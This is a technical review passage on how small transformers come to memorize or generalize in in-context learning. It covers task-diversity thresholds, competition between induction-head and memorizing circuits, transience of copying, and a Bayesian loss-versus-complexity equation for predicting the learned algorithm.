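Real transformers share some of the model's behaviour. Lu and colleagues trained networks with two blocks of softmax attention and MLP layers in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The gaps for the three dimensions nearly coincided when plotted against κ, so the number of tasks needed was again proportional to the dimension. The gap came close to zero at a κ somewhat below 1. The theory also predicts *double descent*, in which the test error peaks when the number of training prompts matches the number of entries in Γ and then falls again. In four architectures, the number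 of prompts at the peak grew as d raised to a power between 1.66 and 2.13, close to the predicted 2. Lu and colleagues don't expect this peak in language models, because they rarely see the same text twice in training.

The linear model helps explain why the threshold number of tasks grows with the dimension, but it doesn't predict the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found in 2023. In 8 dimensions, κ = 1 means 8 tasks, while their base model switched at around 23,000. Part of the difference is in the measurements, since κ = 1 marks where the gap in error closes, while the 2023 threshold marks where the effect of extra data reverses. The training also differed, as Lu and colleagues repeatedly used the same 4,000 prompts in 20 dimensions, while Raventós and colleagues used 128 million fresh prompts.

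Letey (2025), in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, says that the sharp transition persists in nonlinear models, but the experiments show only a steep fall, as one would expect in networks of finite size. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) applied a similar theory to tasks that share a simpler structure. A single layer of softmax attention followed the predicted trends but showed no sharp transition, and its error on tasks from outside the training distribution stayed above that of random guessing.

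Other work has relaxed the assumptions of the linear model. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the transition stays at κ = 1 when the training tasks favour some directions over others, whatever the test tasks are. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) tracks a linear layer during training. With few tasks, the layer's test loss rises while its training loss falls, and with many tasks both fall. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a learner with fixed features to one that changes its features, a contrast similar to lazy and rich training. In both learners, more tasks narrowed the gap between performance on seen and unseen tasks. The fixed-feature learner lost accuracy on the training tasks, while the feature-changing learner mainly improved on new ones.

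### Diversity is more than a count

The variety of training tasks may matter more than their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) tests the effect of variety by drawing training vectors only from a cap on a sphere, the directions within a certain angle of a pole, and testing on vectors from the opposite side. Networks trained on narrow caps learned a specialized solution that failed on these test vectors. They generalized once the angle reached about 120 degrees (a hemisphere is 90), and this threshold barely changed with the dimension of the task. Similar changes appeared with noisy answers and in nonlinear regression.

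The number of tasks and the spread of their directions therefore separately affect which algorithm the network learns. A threshold in one means little unless the study also fixes the other. Definitions of diversity also vary. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that many are too loose to analyse and defines diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that the tasks occupy. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* also finds critical values in Markov-chain tasks, where diversity is the number of chains.

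### Inside the networks, and in pretrained models

Comparing predictions doesn't show how a network computes them. Several procedures compute ridge regression, and Lu and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on which one transformers use. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) looked at hidden states instead. They trained small transformers on rolls of biased dice, on regression in 6 dimensions and on Markov chains. For each training task they computed a *task vector*, the average hidden state after a long prompt from that task minus the average over all tasks.

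On prompts from training tasks, the hidden state was close to a weighted average of the task vectors, with weights close to the probability of each task given the prompt. The discrete estimator combines the training tasks in the same way. On new tasks, the networks relied on summaries of the prompt, such as its ridge solution, stored in directions nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. These directions emerged only when the training data contained enough tasks.

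Yan and colleagues conclude that both procedures can coexist in one network. If so, crossing a diversity threshold could add a second procedure without removing the first, and a network could act like the discrete estimator on familiar prompts and like ridge regression on others. The 2023 results only partly fit this, because above the threshold those networks moved towards ridge regression on their training tasks as well.

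The same group examined 12 pretrained language models and found that information about the task in a prompt concentrates in the middle layers. In one instruction-tuned model, as evidence about a persona accumulated in the prompt, the weights on the corresponding vectors changed much as Bayesian probabilities would. This extends the task-retrieval account to large models but doesn't test the threshold, because these models' training data were already fixed. Testing it would require training language models on text with a controlled number of tasks, and Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide text into tasks at all.

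## Competition between circuits during training

In a *kinetic competition*, the circuit that forms first takes over the network's predictions. The other circuits then receive almost no gradient and nearly stop improving, even if one of them would have reached a lower loss. A training condition can therefore determine which algorithm a network learns just by speeding up one circuit or slowing down another. For example, adding training tasks makes memorizing slower.

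### Why an early lead lasts

Suppose a network contains two circuits, A and B, that both predict the next symbol in a sequence. Circuit A gives the correct symbol a probability a, and circuit B gives it a probability b. The network mixes the two predictions:

p = θa + (1 − θ)b.

The number θ, between 0 and 1, is the *gate*, which training also adjusts. The loss is −log p, so gradient descent changes the gate in proportion to

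(a − b)/p.

The gate thus moves towards whichever circuit currently predicts better. It also scales how fast each circuit learns, because the gradient of the loss multiplies the gradient of a by θ/p and the gradient of b by (1 − θ)/p.

If a = 0.4, b = 0.1 and θ = 0.5, both factors equal 2. If θ then rises to 0.99 while a and b stay the same, A's factor becomes 2.5 and B's becomes 0.025, so B learns about 80 times more slowly than before. B might have reached b = 0.9 with enough training, but the formulas use only its current predictions.

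Gibson, Cui and Reddy make this argument in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (April 2026). It assumes that the gate adjusts faster than the circuits and that the circuits have separate weights. B's factor never becomes exactly zero. If B keeps improving slowly until b exceeds a, the gate reverses, so an early lead can be temporary.

### Four algorithms for Markov chains

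Gibson and colleagues tested the argument on a task that Park and colleagues introduced in December 2024, in which a network predicts sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. In a *Markov chain*, the next state depends only on the current one, so a table of transition probabilities describes the chain completely.

Park and colleagues identified four algorithms, which differ in two ways. The network uses either *one-point statistics* (how often each state occurs in the sequence) or *two-point statistics* (how often each state follows each other state). It then either memorizes, using the statistics to recognize one of the training chains and look up that chain's transition table, or generalizes, predicting directly from the statistics.

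For example, take two states, A and B, and the sequence A B A B A B A. Suppose the network has trained on just two chains, one that switches state 90 percent of the time and one that switches 10 percent of the time.

| Algorithm | How it predicts | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| One-point generalizing | Share of B in the sequence | 0.44 |
| Two-point generalizing | Share of B among the states that followed an A | 0.80 |
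| One-point memorizing | Average of the stored chains, weighted by how well their state frequencies fit | 0.50 |
| Two-point memorizing | Average of the stored chains, weighted by how well their transitions fit | 0.90 |

The generalizing algorithms add one imaginary observation per state, so they estimate B's share of the sequence as (3 + 1)/(7 + 2). Both stored chains visit A and B equally often, so state frequencies don't distinguish them.

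Two-point memorizing needs the least evidence. With 128 training chains, it comes close to its best performance after about 100 symbols, while two-point generalizing needs about 10,000 symbols to match that performance. On a chain outside the training set, however, two-point memorizing looks up the wrong table.

Every network starts with one-point generalizing, and what it learns next depends on the number of training chains. With few chains, it moves to one-point memorizing and then gradually to two-point memorizing. With many chains, it switches abruptly to two-point generalizing. With an intermediate number, it generalizes only temporarily. With 128 chains, Park and colleagues saw the error on new chains drop after about 600 training steps and later rise, while the error on the training chains stayed low.

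### The circuits behind the four phases

Gibson and colleagues reproduced these phases in two-layer transformers with 8 to 1,024 chains of ten states, then traced the circuit for each. They replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average over many sequences, measured how much the predictions changed, and kept the connections that mattered.

In one-point generalizing, the first attention layer averages over the whole sequence, and the first MLP layer turns the average into a prediction. One-point memorizing starts with the same average, but both MLP layers combine it with the current state to retrieve a stored transition table.

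Two-point generalizing uses an *induction head*, a circuit that researchers had already found in language models. The first attention layer copies into each position the state that came before it. The second attention layer then attends to the positions where that copied state matches the current state, and averages the states at those positions. In the sequence A B A B A B A, the current state is A. The first layer has copied A into the position of each B, so the second layer attends to the Bs and outputs B.

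Two-point memorizing keeps the first step but replaces the second. The first MLP layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence. This average, the *task vector*, identifies the chain. Unlike the task vectors of Yan and colleagues, it belongs to a single sequence. The second MLP layer combines the task vector with the current state and outputs the corresponding row of the stored table.

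The first MLP layer has to be nonlinear for this to work. The sequences AAABBB and ABABAB have the same counts of each state in the first positions of their pairs, and the same counts in the second positions. Averaging any linear code of the pairs therefore gives the same result for both sequences, although their transitions differ greatly.

Gibson and colleagues tested whether the task vector determines the prediction. They ran a network on a sequence from one chain and stored the output of the second attention layer. They then ran it on a sequence from another chain, replacing that layer's output with the stored one. The network made its prediction by applying the first chain's transition table to the current state of the second sequence. Further tests indicated that the vector encodes which chain is likely, not the transition frequencies.

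The wiring is less certain than the role of the task vector. For networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, the traced circuit for two-point memorizing performed poorly on its own, and it needed many more connections to restore performance. The replacement test still worked on those networks.

### How long an induction head takes to form

How quickly the induction head forms matters because it competes with memorization. To calculate this speed, Gibson and colleagues reduced the transformer to a model with a few parameters, two of which turned out to matter. The parameter δ is how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and β is how strongly the second layer attends to matching positions.

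Each half of the induction head seems useless without the other. A rough calculation finds a benefit only from the product βδ, which is zero when training starts and is also positive if both numbers become negative. A more careful calculation finds two small effects that push each number upwards on its own. First, a state has a slightly raised chance of returning after two steps, so attending to the previous state helps a little by itself. Second, even when the first layer only averages, the average at a position contains slightly more of the state that tends to precede it, which gives the second layer something to match. For sequences of length N, the early growth rates are

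dβ/dt ≈ I·H/(3N) and dδ/dt ≈ F/(3N).

Here I and F are constants that depend on the set of chains (F is about 0.08 for these ten-state chains), and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which grows like ln N. Once β and δ are large enough, the loss drops steeply. β grows faster, so it determines the timing, and the induction head forms after a time proportional to N/ln N. With sequences of 1,024 symbols instead of 256, the head should take 3.2 times as many steps to form. If the network learns to predict every symbol in the sequence, not just the last, the time is proportional to N/(ln N)², and the same change in length should take about 2.6 times as many steps.

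Gibson and colleagues tested the explanation by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence at random, which removes the raised chance of return. As predicted, β still grew in proportion to time, while δ grew in proportion to the square of time.

The formula for the formation time held in larger transformers trained with plain stochastic gradient descent and a simple learned bonus for each distance between positions. It failed with AdamW and prediction at every position, where the formation time was roughly constant, probably because AdamW rescales gradients by their typical size. It also failed with *rotary embeddings*, which encode position by rotating vectors. The networks used to map the four phases were trained with AdamW and used rotary embeddings, so the formula does not cover them. In those networks too, however, the induction head's formation time doesn't depend on the number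 of chains.

### The first boundary

Memorizing, in contrast, slows down as chains are added. With enough chains, the induction head should therefore start to form before the memorizing circuit. Gibson and colleagues found this boundary at about 94 chains. They counted a network as generalizing if a measure of its induction-head attention exceeded 0.45 at some point during training.

At 94 chains, 64 networks that differed only in their seeds split into two groups, with few cases in between. The induction head formed early in one group and had not formed after 50,000 steps in the other. The boundary between memorizing and generalizing also varies with the seed. The curve that shows a sharp change at this boundary aligns 16 seeds at their individual boundaries, so it hides the spread between them.

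The boundary could have causes other than speed. One-point memorizing also becomes a worse predictor as chains are added, and a tradeoff between an algorithm's loss and its complexity could explain the same transitions. Two interventions help separate the effects of speed from those of prediction quality.

In one experiment, Gibson and colleagues cut the gradient for attention to the previous state to a tenth without changing the forward pass. The boundary between the two algorithms roughly doubled. Since neither algorithm's best possible loss had changed, the shift must come from the speed of learning. This is the strongest evidence that the algorithms compete on how fast they are learned.

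The other intervention gave the second MLP layer a label for the chain that had generated the sequence. Memorization sped up, and the boundary rose about tenfold. This result is harder to interpret, because a network given the label predicts better as well as learning faster. It is consistent with the kinetic account but doesn't rule out one based on loss.

### A race that theory can time

Nguyen and Reddy (2024) studied a simpler competition in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. They gave a one-layer transformer 100 items labeled +1 or −1, then repeated one item without its label. Each item kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the context or memorize the labels of all K items in the training set.

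Their simplified model adds the scores of two separate circuits, an attention head that copies and an MLP that memorizes. Let c be the average probability that the MLP still gives to the wrong label. It starts near one half and falls as the MLP memorizes. The attention head learns at a rate proportional to c/N, where N is the number of labelled items in the context, so it almost stops learning once little error is left. It forms only if, during training,

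2∫c dt reaches N√(2π)·e^(−β₀),

where β₀ is the initial strength of its attention to matching items.

This condition explains why seeds split into two groups. The integral grows quickly at first and then levels off. A network meets its requirement early if the requirement is below that level, and never meets it if the requirement is even slightly above. Near the boundary, at about 10,000 items, roughly 250 seeds showed this split. The requirement depends exponentially on β₀, so small differences in the starting weights can put two networks' requirements on opposite sides of that level.

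Nguyen and Reddy also used the integral to test whether the MLP had reached its storage capacity. If it could not memorize all the items, c would never reach zero and the integral would grow without limit. In separate experiments with 500 to 50,000 items, the integral stayed finite, so the MLP was still below capacity at the boundary. The integral's final value grew in proportion to K^0.7. Setting this equal to the requirement, which is proportional to N, puts the boundary at a number of items proportional to N^(1/0.7), or about N^1.43. The measured exponent in the original transformer was 1.41. This agreement is good evidence because the 0.7 came from MLPs trained without any attention layer.

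In a random context, one label is usually slightly more common than the other, and the theory also predicts that this small imbalance pushes the attention head in the right direction. When each context contained exactly 50 labels of each kind, many more networks failed to learn to copy. A feature of the data that hardly affects the task can therefore determine which algorithm forms.

### Generalization that fades

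A network can later lose the algorithm it learned first. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, discovered this *transience*. They trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth to classify. The labels stayed fixed during training, so a network could either copy the label from the context or recall it from training. To test for copying, they relabelled the characters 0 and 1 at random.

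Accuracy on this test rose and then declined while the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, whereas most of the new runs lasted up to 50 million. Adding layers had no consistent effect. Adding classes of characters raised the peak and slowed the decline, but copying still faded. The experiments covered many settings, with only two seeds for each.

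The model of Nguyen and Reddy shows how this can happen. After the attention head has formed, the loss is approximately

c₃e^(−w) + λw²/2,

where w is the strength of the head's output, c₃ measures how much the MLP has left to memorize, and λ is a penalty on w. The first term also shows that a strong head slows memorizing by a factor of e^w. With λ = 0.001, the best value of w is about 5.2 when c₃ = 1, and memorizing then proceeds about 190 times more slowly. But it does proceed. When c₃ has dropped to 0.001, the best w is 0.57, and at 0.00001 it is 0.01. Once the MLP knows the labels, the penalty removes a head that no longer reduces the loss.

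This mechanism requires a stronger penalty on the attention head than on the MLP. In the model, fading doesn't occur without a penalty on w. Singh and colleagues found a seemingly opposite effect in 2023, when a penalty on the squared weights reduced the fading of copying and may even have eliminated it. The two results are compatible because a penalty on all the weights also penalizes those that store the memorized labels. Which effect is larger depends on where the penalty is applied, and Nguyen and Reddy say that the two effects are hard to separate in larger networks.

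### Circuits that share parts

The circuits are separate in both the gate argument and Nguyen and Reddy's model. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that the circuits can share parts. They trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on a similar task, with 12,800 classes of characters and two labelled images in each context.

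Copying again faded, and the network ended up with a strategy that combined memory and context. This strategy worked if the correct label appeared anywhere in the context, even next to the wrong image, and hardly worked if that label was missing. To see which strategy dominated, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the context. A network that copies then gives the swapped label, while one that uses the final strategy gives the label from training. The answers shifted gradually from the swapped label to the label from training, and both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

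The two strategies use the same second-layer heads, which attend to a label and copy it to the output. In the first layer, the heads attend to the previous position for the copying strategy, which links each label to the image before it, but to their own position for the final strategy. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining the finished second layer with the first layer from earlier stages of training. For stages after the second-layer circuit had formed, each hybrid network behaved like the original network at the stage its first layer came from.

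Copying appears, even though it is later replaced, because it shares heads with the final strategy. In this set-up, copying can't emerge quickly on its own and depends on second-layer heads that develop as the final strategy slowly forms. If the final strategy forms too quickly, copying doesn't emerge. The circuits therefore both help and hinder each other, an interaction called "strategy coopetition".

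In the Markov-chain networks, the circuits share a different part. When these networks switch from generalizing to memorizing, the first layer still attends to the previous state, but the second layer changes. The gate formula can be a useful approximation in such networks, but it leaves out how one circuit helps another. Sharing also complicates the experiment that slowed the induction head, because it slowed attention to the previous state, which two-point memorizing also needs. However, the competitor at the first boundary is one-point memorizing, which does not need it.

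### The second boundary

In Markov-chain networks, the induction head persists longer as the number of chains grows. Gibson and colleagues measured the time between its formation and the point where the training loss fell below the best that two-point generalizing can achieve, which only a network that has memorized something can do. Up to an additive term, this time grew in proportion to

1/(K₂ − K)²,

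with K₂ at about 7,000 chains. According to this fit, the added delay is four times as long at 4,000 chains as at 1,000, and it becomes infinite at 7,000. Beyond that point, the network should never return to memorizing. The regression threshold of Raventós and colleagues marks a similar change.

The boundary at 7,000 is an extrapolation that depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A second estimate uses the share of chains that a network memorizes, which declines beyond about 256 chains. A straight line through these shares reaches zero near 5,000. This roughly agrees with the first estimate, but it is also an extrapolation, and the shares themselves are the end points of curves fitted to unfinished training runs.

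Gibson and colleagues attribute this boundary to storage. They built a smaller model that contains only the steps of two-point memorizing and varied the size of each part. The threshold number of chains at which memorizing lost its advantage rose roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to a length of about 100, the number of entries in a transition table. Removing a hidden layer from the part that turns the task vector into a prediction lowered this threshold about tenfold, while deepening the part that builds the vector made almost no difference. The limit therefore seems to come from retrieving the right table, which is harder than recognizing the chain.

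The smaller model also learned to generalize without an induction head when the task vector was long enough and there were enough chains. A different circuit can therefore perform the same function, and a network that stops memorizing for lack of storage does not necessarily switch to an induction head.

The two boundaries help to settle a disagreement about why networks generalize as tasks are added. Nguyen and Reddy found a race between circuits in which capacity was not a constraint, while other work had pointed to limited capacity. In the Markov-chain networks, both explanations hold, but at different numbers of chains. The network first learns the algorithm that wins the race, and its capacity determines whether it keeps that algorithm.

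### When training time selects the algorithm

Between the boundaries, which algorithm the network has depends on when training stops. Outside them, the stopping point matters less once the initial phase of one-point generalizing is over.

| Number of chains | Algorithm after moderate training | Algorithm after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | One-point memorizing | Two-point memorizing |
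| About 94 to 7,000 | Two-point generalizing | Two-point memorizing |
| Above about 7,000 | Two-point generalizing | Two-point generalizing (extrapolated) |

In the middle row, training time is a selector in the full sense because it determines whether the network can handle new chains. In the first row, it changes only which statistics the network uses to recognize a stored chain.

Singh and colleagues described transience in 2023 as the opposite of grokking. In both, the algorithm that forms fastest is not the one that training eventually favours, so the outcome depends on when training stops. On modular addition with enough data, the memorizing algorithm forms faster, but weight decay eventually favours the generalizing one. On Markov chains, the induction head forms quickly, but stored chains predict the training sequences better.

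The number of training steps matters mainly relative to the time each circuit needs to form, which depends on the learning rate, the data and the architecture. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the formation of the induction head, they had to train for ten times as many steps to give it a fair chance.

Changing the training data can also remove the effect of training time. In Singh and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the image to classify was usually a different drawing of a character that appeared in the context. When they used the identical drawing from the context, the long-run preference for the final strategy disappeared, and copying persisted.

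## Predicting the learned algorithm from loss and complexity

If circuits race, training conditions matter because they change how fast each circuit forms. A rival explanation, selection by *preference*, is that training ends with the candidate algorithm that best balances fit to the training data against complexity, and that conditions matter because they change the candidates' fit or complexity. "Preference" here means only that the outcome depends on these properties and not on which algorithm forms first.

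Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues turned this idea into an equation in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). The equation predicts a network's outputs from the number of training steps and the number of training tasks, without using its weights.

### Three tasks and a measure of distance

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on three kinds of sequence, each built from M training tasks.

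| Task | Sequence | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | Draws from one of M urns, each with its own mix of ball types | Average of the stored urns, weighted by how well they fit the draws | Share of each type so far, after adding one to every count |
| Regression | Pairs x, y from one of M hidden vectors | Discrete estimator | Ridge regression |
| Classification | Noisy, labelled copies of items from a set of M, then one of those items again without its label | Labels of the stored items that match best | Labels of the items in the sequence that match best |

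For each set-up they ran 11 trainings, with M between 4 and 4,096, usually for 100,000 steps. To place a network between the two predictors, they used the *relative distance*

s = ½ · [1 + (d(h, gen) − d(h, mem)) / d(gen, mem)],

where h stands for the network's predictions and d for the distance between two sets of predictions. It is 0 for a network that matches the generalizing predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorizing predictor.

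In regression, d is the mean squared difference. Suppose the network's predictions lie some fraction of the way along the straight line from the generalizing to the memorizing predictor, plus an error at right angles to that line. The error adds the same amount to both distances and cancels, so s is exactly that fraction. But a network far from both predictors can still score 0.5, so Wurgaft and colleagues also checked the absolute distances and applied their equation only once a blend of the two predictors described the network well.

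### The equation

They treat training as Bayesian inference over the two predictors. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the memorizing predictor after training are its odds beforehand, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the two predictors give to the training data. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

η = γN^(1−α) · (L_gen − L_mem) − ln 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β).

Here η is the log-odds of the memorizing predictor, N is the number of training steps, L is a predictor's average loss on the training tasks, and K is its complexity. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the equation to the network. The network's output then gives weight p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)) to the memorizing predictor and 1 − p to the generalizing one.

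The loss term measures the evidence. On average, each new sequence raises the log-odds by the loss gap, so this term would grow in proportion to N for an ideal Bayesian learner, but networks learn less from each sequence. Their loss typically exceeds its final value by A/N^α. Summing this excess over N steps gives a total proportional to N^(1−α), which Wurgaft and colleagues take as the effective amount of data. Their derivation also divides by the predictor's average loss, which varies with the predictor and with M, yet the fits treat γ as one constant.

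The complexity term expresses a bias toward simple solutions. Before any data, a predictor of complexity K has a probability proportional to 2^(−K^β).

As an example with invented numbers, let α be 0.5, γ times the loss gap be 0.1, and the complexity term be 20.

| Training steps | Loss term | η | Weight of the memorizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.0 | −10.0 | 0.005% |
| 30,000 | 17.3 | −2.7 | 6% |
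| 40,000 | 20.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 50,000 | 22.4 | 2.4 | 91% |
| 60,000 | 24.5 | 4.5 | 99% |

The evidence builds up smoothly, but the network changes from the generalizing predictor to the memorizing one over a fairly short stretch of training. With more tasks, the memorizing predictor is more complex because it has more to store, and its loss advantage is smaller because a large sample of tasks resembles the full distribution. With few tasks, the memorizing predictor has much lower loss and is only slightly more complex, so the network memorizes almost from the start. With many tasks, the network generalizes for a long time.

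### File size as a measure of complexity

K stands for *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes something. No procedure can calculate it in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by file compression. They wrote each predictor as Python code, removed the comments, added any arrays it needed (such as the table of stored urns), and compressed the code and arrays together with four standard programs. Their estimate is the size of the smallest resulting file, in bits. This estimate grows with M for the memorizing predictor and stays the same for the generalizing one.

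These raw sizes are far too large to serve as a penalty. For example, 1,024 regression tasks in 8 dimensions, at 32 bits per number, take 262,144 bits, and random numbers hardly compress. Without the exponent β, the loss term would have to offset log-odds of about 180,000, compared with about 350 when β = 0.5. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed β, the equation penalized complexity much too strongly, and when they removed α, it predicted memorization much too early.

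The estimate also doesn't account for how easily a transformer can implement an algorithm. It leaves out the PyTorch library that the code calls, so a routine for solving ridge regression's equations adds almost nothing to the estimate, while a transformer has to build one from its layers. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this, and it caused a failure in classification with 16-dimensional items. Networks trained on few items memorized them, although the memorizing and generalizing predictors had similar losses and compressed code of about the same size. In those three conditions, the researchers multiplied the code size of the generalizing predictor by 5. The equation then fit well, though it still gave memorizing too little weight at some small values of M. They introduced the factor in response to the behaviour the equation was supposed to predict, so these cases are evidence against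 the complexity measure.

### How well the equation fits

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ separately for 72 maps, each covering all the steps and task numbers for one set-up. The maps differed in MLP width, sequence length and task dimension. For each map, they fitted to the network's predictions on 80 percent of the grid and kept the rest for testing. The equation's predictions matched the networks' with a mean R² of 0.97 for regression, a mean agreement of 0.92 for classification and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for balls and urns. The predicted weight of the memorizing predictor also correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the relative distance, which they had not used for fitting.

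Wurgaft and colleagues' equation uses only three constants per map, while Park and colleagues' method of fitting a separate blend at every point would need more than 900 for many of these maps. The held-out points came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so the equation mostly had to interpolate, which makes the test easier than it looks. Wurgaft and colleagues also refitted the constants for every map, so their results show that one form of equation suits many set-ups, but not that the constants from one network predict the boundary in another.

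Networks with wider MLPs memorized more, which moved the boundary to larger numbers of tasks. The equation matched this once β was refitted for each width, and the fitted β fell exponentially as width grew. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the complexity penalty is weaker in larger models. A stricter test would be to extend the exponential trend to an untried width and predict the boundary there in advance. Weight decay, learning rate and initialization scale, like width, don't appear in the equation, so they can affect its predictions only through its constants.

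### Time to transience

The equation also predicts when a network that generalizes will turn to memorizing. Setting η to zero and solving for N gives

N* = [ln 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) / (γ · (L_gen − L_mem))]^(1/(1−α)).

With the invented numbers above, N* = (20/0.1)² = 40,000. Suppose the number of tasks quadruples and β is 0.5. If storage dominates the complexity term, that term roughly doubles to 40, and N* rises to 160,000, in proportion to the number of tasks. If γ times the loss gap also falls from 0.1 to 0.08, N* rises to 250,000, growing faster than the number of tasks. The superlinear growth that Wurgaft and colleagues report therefore depends on the fitted constants and on how quickly the loss gap closes.

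They tested the formula on balls and urns, with up to 10 million training steps for 512 tasks. The times matched the prediction at first, but at the last two observed points the networks moved toward memorizing more slowly than predicted. The learning rate decreased during these runs. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped partway between the two predictors, which the equation doesn't allow, since η keeps growing as long as memorizing has the lower loss.

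Other regression experiments found slower growth, though they timed a different event. In the runs of Raventós and colleagues, the step at which networks came closest to ridge regression grew as M^0.47. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues recorded the step with the lowest error on new tasks. It rose from 2,570 with 16 tasks to 14,700 with 128, less than a sixfold increase for eight times as many tasks. Both steps mark the point where networks begin to move away from ridge regression, while N* marks the later point where the two predictors have equal weight. Measuring this earlier point and N* in the same networks would show whether they grow at different rates.

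### Slow drift or none

The equation predicts that a network will eventually memorize if memorizing has any advantage in loss. This conflicts with the conclusion of Raventós and colleagues that, above a certain number of tasks, more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues claim to refute that conclusion. In regression with 256 and 512 tasks, their networks moved closer to ridge regression throughout 100,000 steps, but they moved closer to the discrete estimator even faster, so the relative distance kept rising.

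Both observations can be true of one network. Its squared distance from ridge regression is s² times the squared distance between the two predictors, plus the squared error perpendicular to the line between them. Suppose the predictors are 1 apart in squared distance, the relative distance s rises from 0.05 to 0.15, and the perpendicular squared error falls from 0.10 to 0.02. The squared distance from ridge regression then falls from 0.103 to 0.043, although the network has moved toward memorizing. The distance Raventós and colleagues relied on can't detect this drift, but the relative distance can.

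Wurgaft and colleagues infer from the drift that the network will end up memorizing, though the drift doesn't prove this and they concede that it may take very long training. Some of their own runs at a constant learning rate levelled off, which makes the inference less secure. The Markov-chain results in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* point to a third possibility, in which a network never memorizes because it can't store and retrieve enough chains. The equation doesn't include a storage limit, and it gives a finite time for any finite number of tasks, provided that memorizing has the lower loss.

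### Similar trade-offs by other routes

Carroll and colleagues reached a similar trade-off through singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. For two solutions u and v, the log-odds in favour of u after n examples are approximately

n · (loss of v − loss of u) + ln n · (λ of v − λ of u).

The complexity λ, called the *local learning coefficient*, counts effective parameters, excluding directions in which the weights can change without raising the loss. Suppose u has a loss 0.01 higher than v's but a λ 10 lower. Then u is favored until n/ln n reaches 1,000, at about 9,100 examples.

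Carroll and colleagues estimated λ by perturbing the weights of trained networks and measuring how much the loss rose on average. As predicted, the λ of networks that memorized increased with the number of tasks, and it passed that of the ridge solution around the number at which generalization became temporary. Above 32 tasks it unexpectedly stopped rising, and they suspect that those networks only partly implemented the discrete estimator. Unlike file size, λ takes the architecture into account, but estimating it requires a network that has already learned the solution. They couldn't estimate it for the memorizing solution at large numbers of tasks, where no network learned that solution, so their support for the trade-off is qualitative.

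Carroll and colleagues faced the same puzzle about high task diversity. Their theory implies that networks should always eventually stop using ridge regression, but networks with 2.65 million weights kept using it when trained on 362 or more tasks. The researchers consider limited capacity, insufficient training and a loss of the ability to change late in training as explanations, without settling on any of them.

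*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) starts from *prequential coding*, a way of compressing data in which a model trained on the earlier data points encodes the next one. The total number of bits is an upper limit on the length of the shortest description of the data, and it is small when the model is simple and learns quickly. Training a model to predict each item of a sequence from the earlier ones, as language models are trained, minimizes the same kind of total, so it favours in-context learners whose inferred rules are both accurate and simple. This does not directly predict when a network will memorize its tasks, but it gives a reason for the simplicity bias that Wurgaft and colleagues assume.

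*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to ordinary classification. A predictor's total length is its own length in bits plus the number of examples times the excess bits it needs per label. If one feature takes 500 more bits to describe than another but saves 0.05 bits per example, using it gives a shorter total length beyond 10,000 examples. In the experiments, networks sorted images of handwritten digits into small and large numbers. The images had colours that partly revealed the answer, and watermarks that were hard to learn but revealed which group an image came from. As the amount of data grew, the features the networks relied on changed in the same order as those used by the predictors with the shortest total length.

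### Speed or preference

Gibson and colleagues moved the first boundary just by slowing the induction head, which is the strongest evidence against a pure preference explanation. The losses and complexities of the finished algorithms stayed the same, so with fixed constants the equation predicts no shift.

Refitting the constants could hide this failure, because a larger γ or a smaller β also moves the boundary to more tasks. But with α = 0.5, doubling γ divides the time to transience by four at every number of tasks, whereas slowing the induction head should matter most near the first boundary, where it determines which circuit forms early. One new set of constants would have to fit both the shifted boundary and the times at which later networks switch to memorizing.

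Defenders of the preference explanation could reply that complexity should be defined relative to a particular learner, so an algorithm that the network has trouble learning is a complex one. Marty and colleagues' measure does this by counting the extra data a slow learner needs. This definition preserves the equation but makes it depend on learning speed. If slowing a circuit makes its algorithm more complex by definition, the preference and speed explanations no longer differ.

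Preference alone also doesn't easily explain why the timing of training conditions matters. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports that transformers settle on a reasoning or a memorizing solution within perhaps a few thousand steps near the start of training. With plain gradient descent and momentum, constant weight decay did worse than weight decay applied only in the right window. The effect didn't appear in grokking on modular arithmetic, so it may be limited to tasks where the network can learn either solution.

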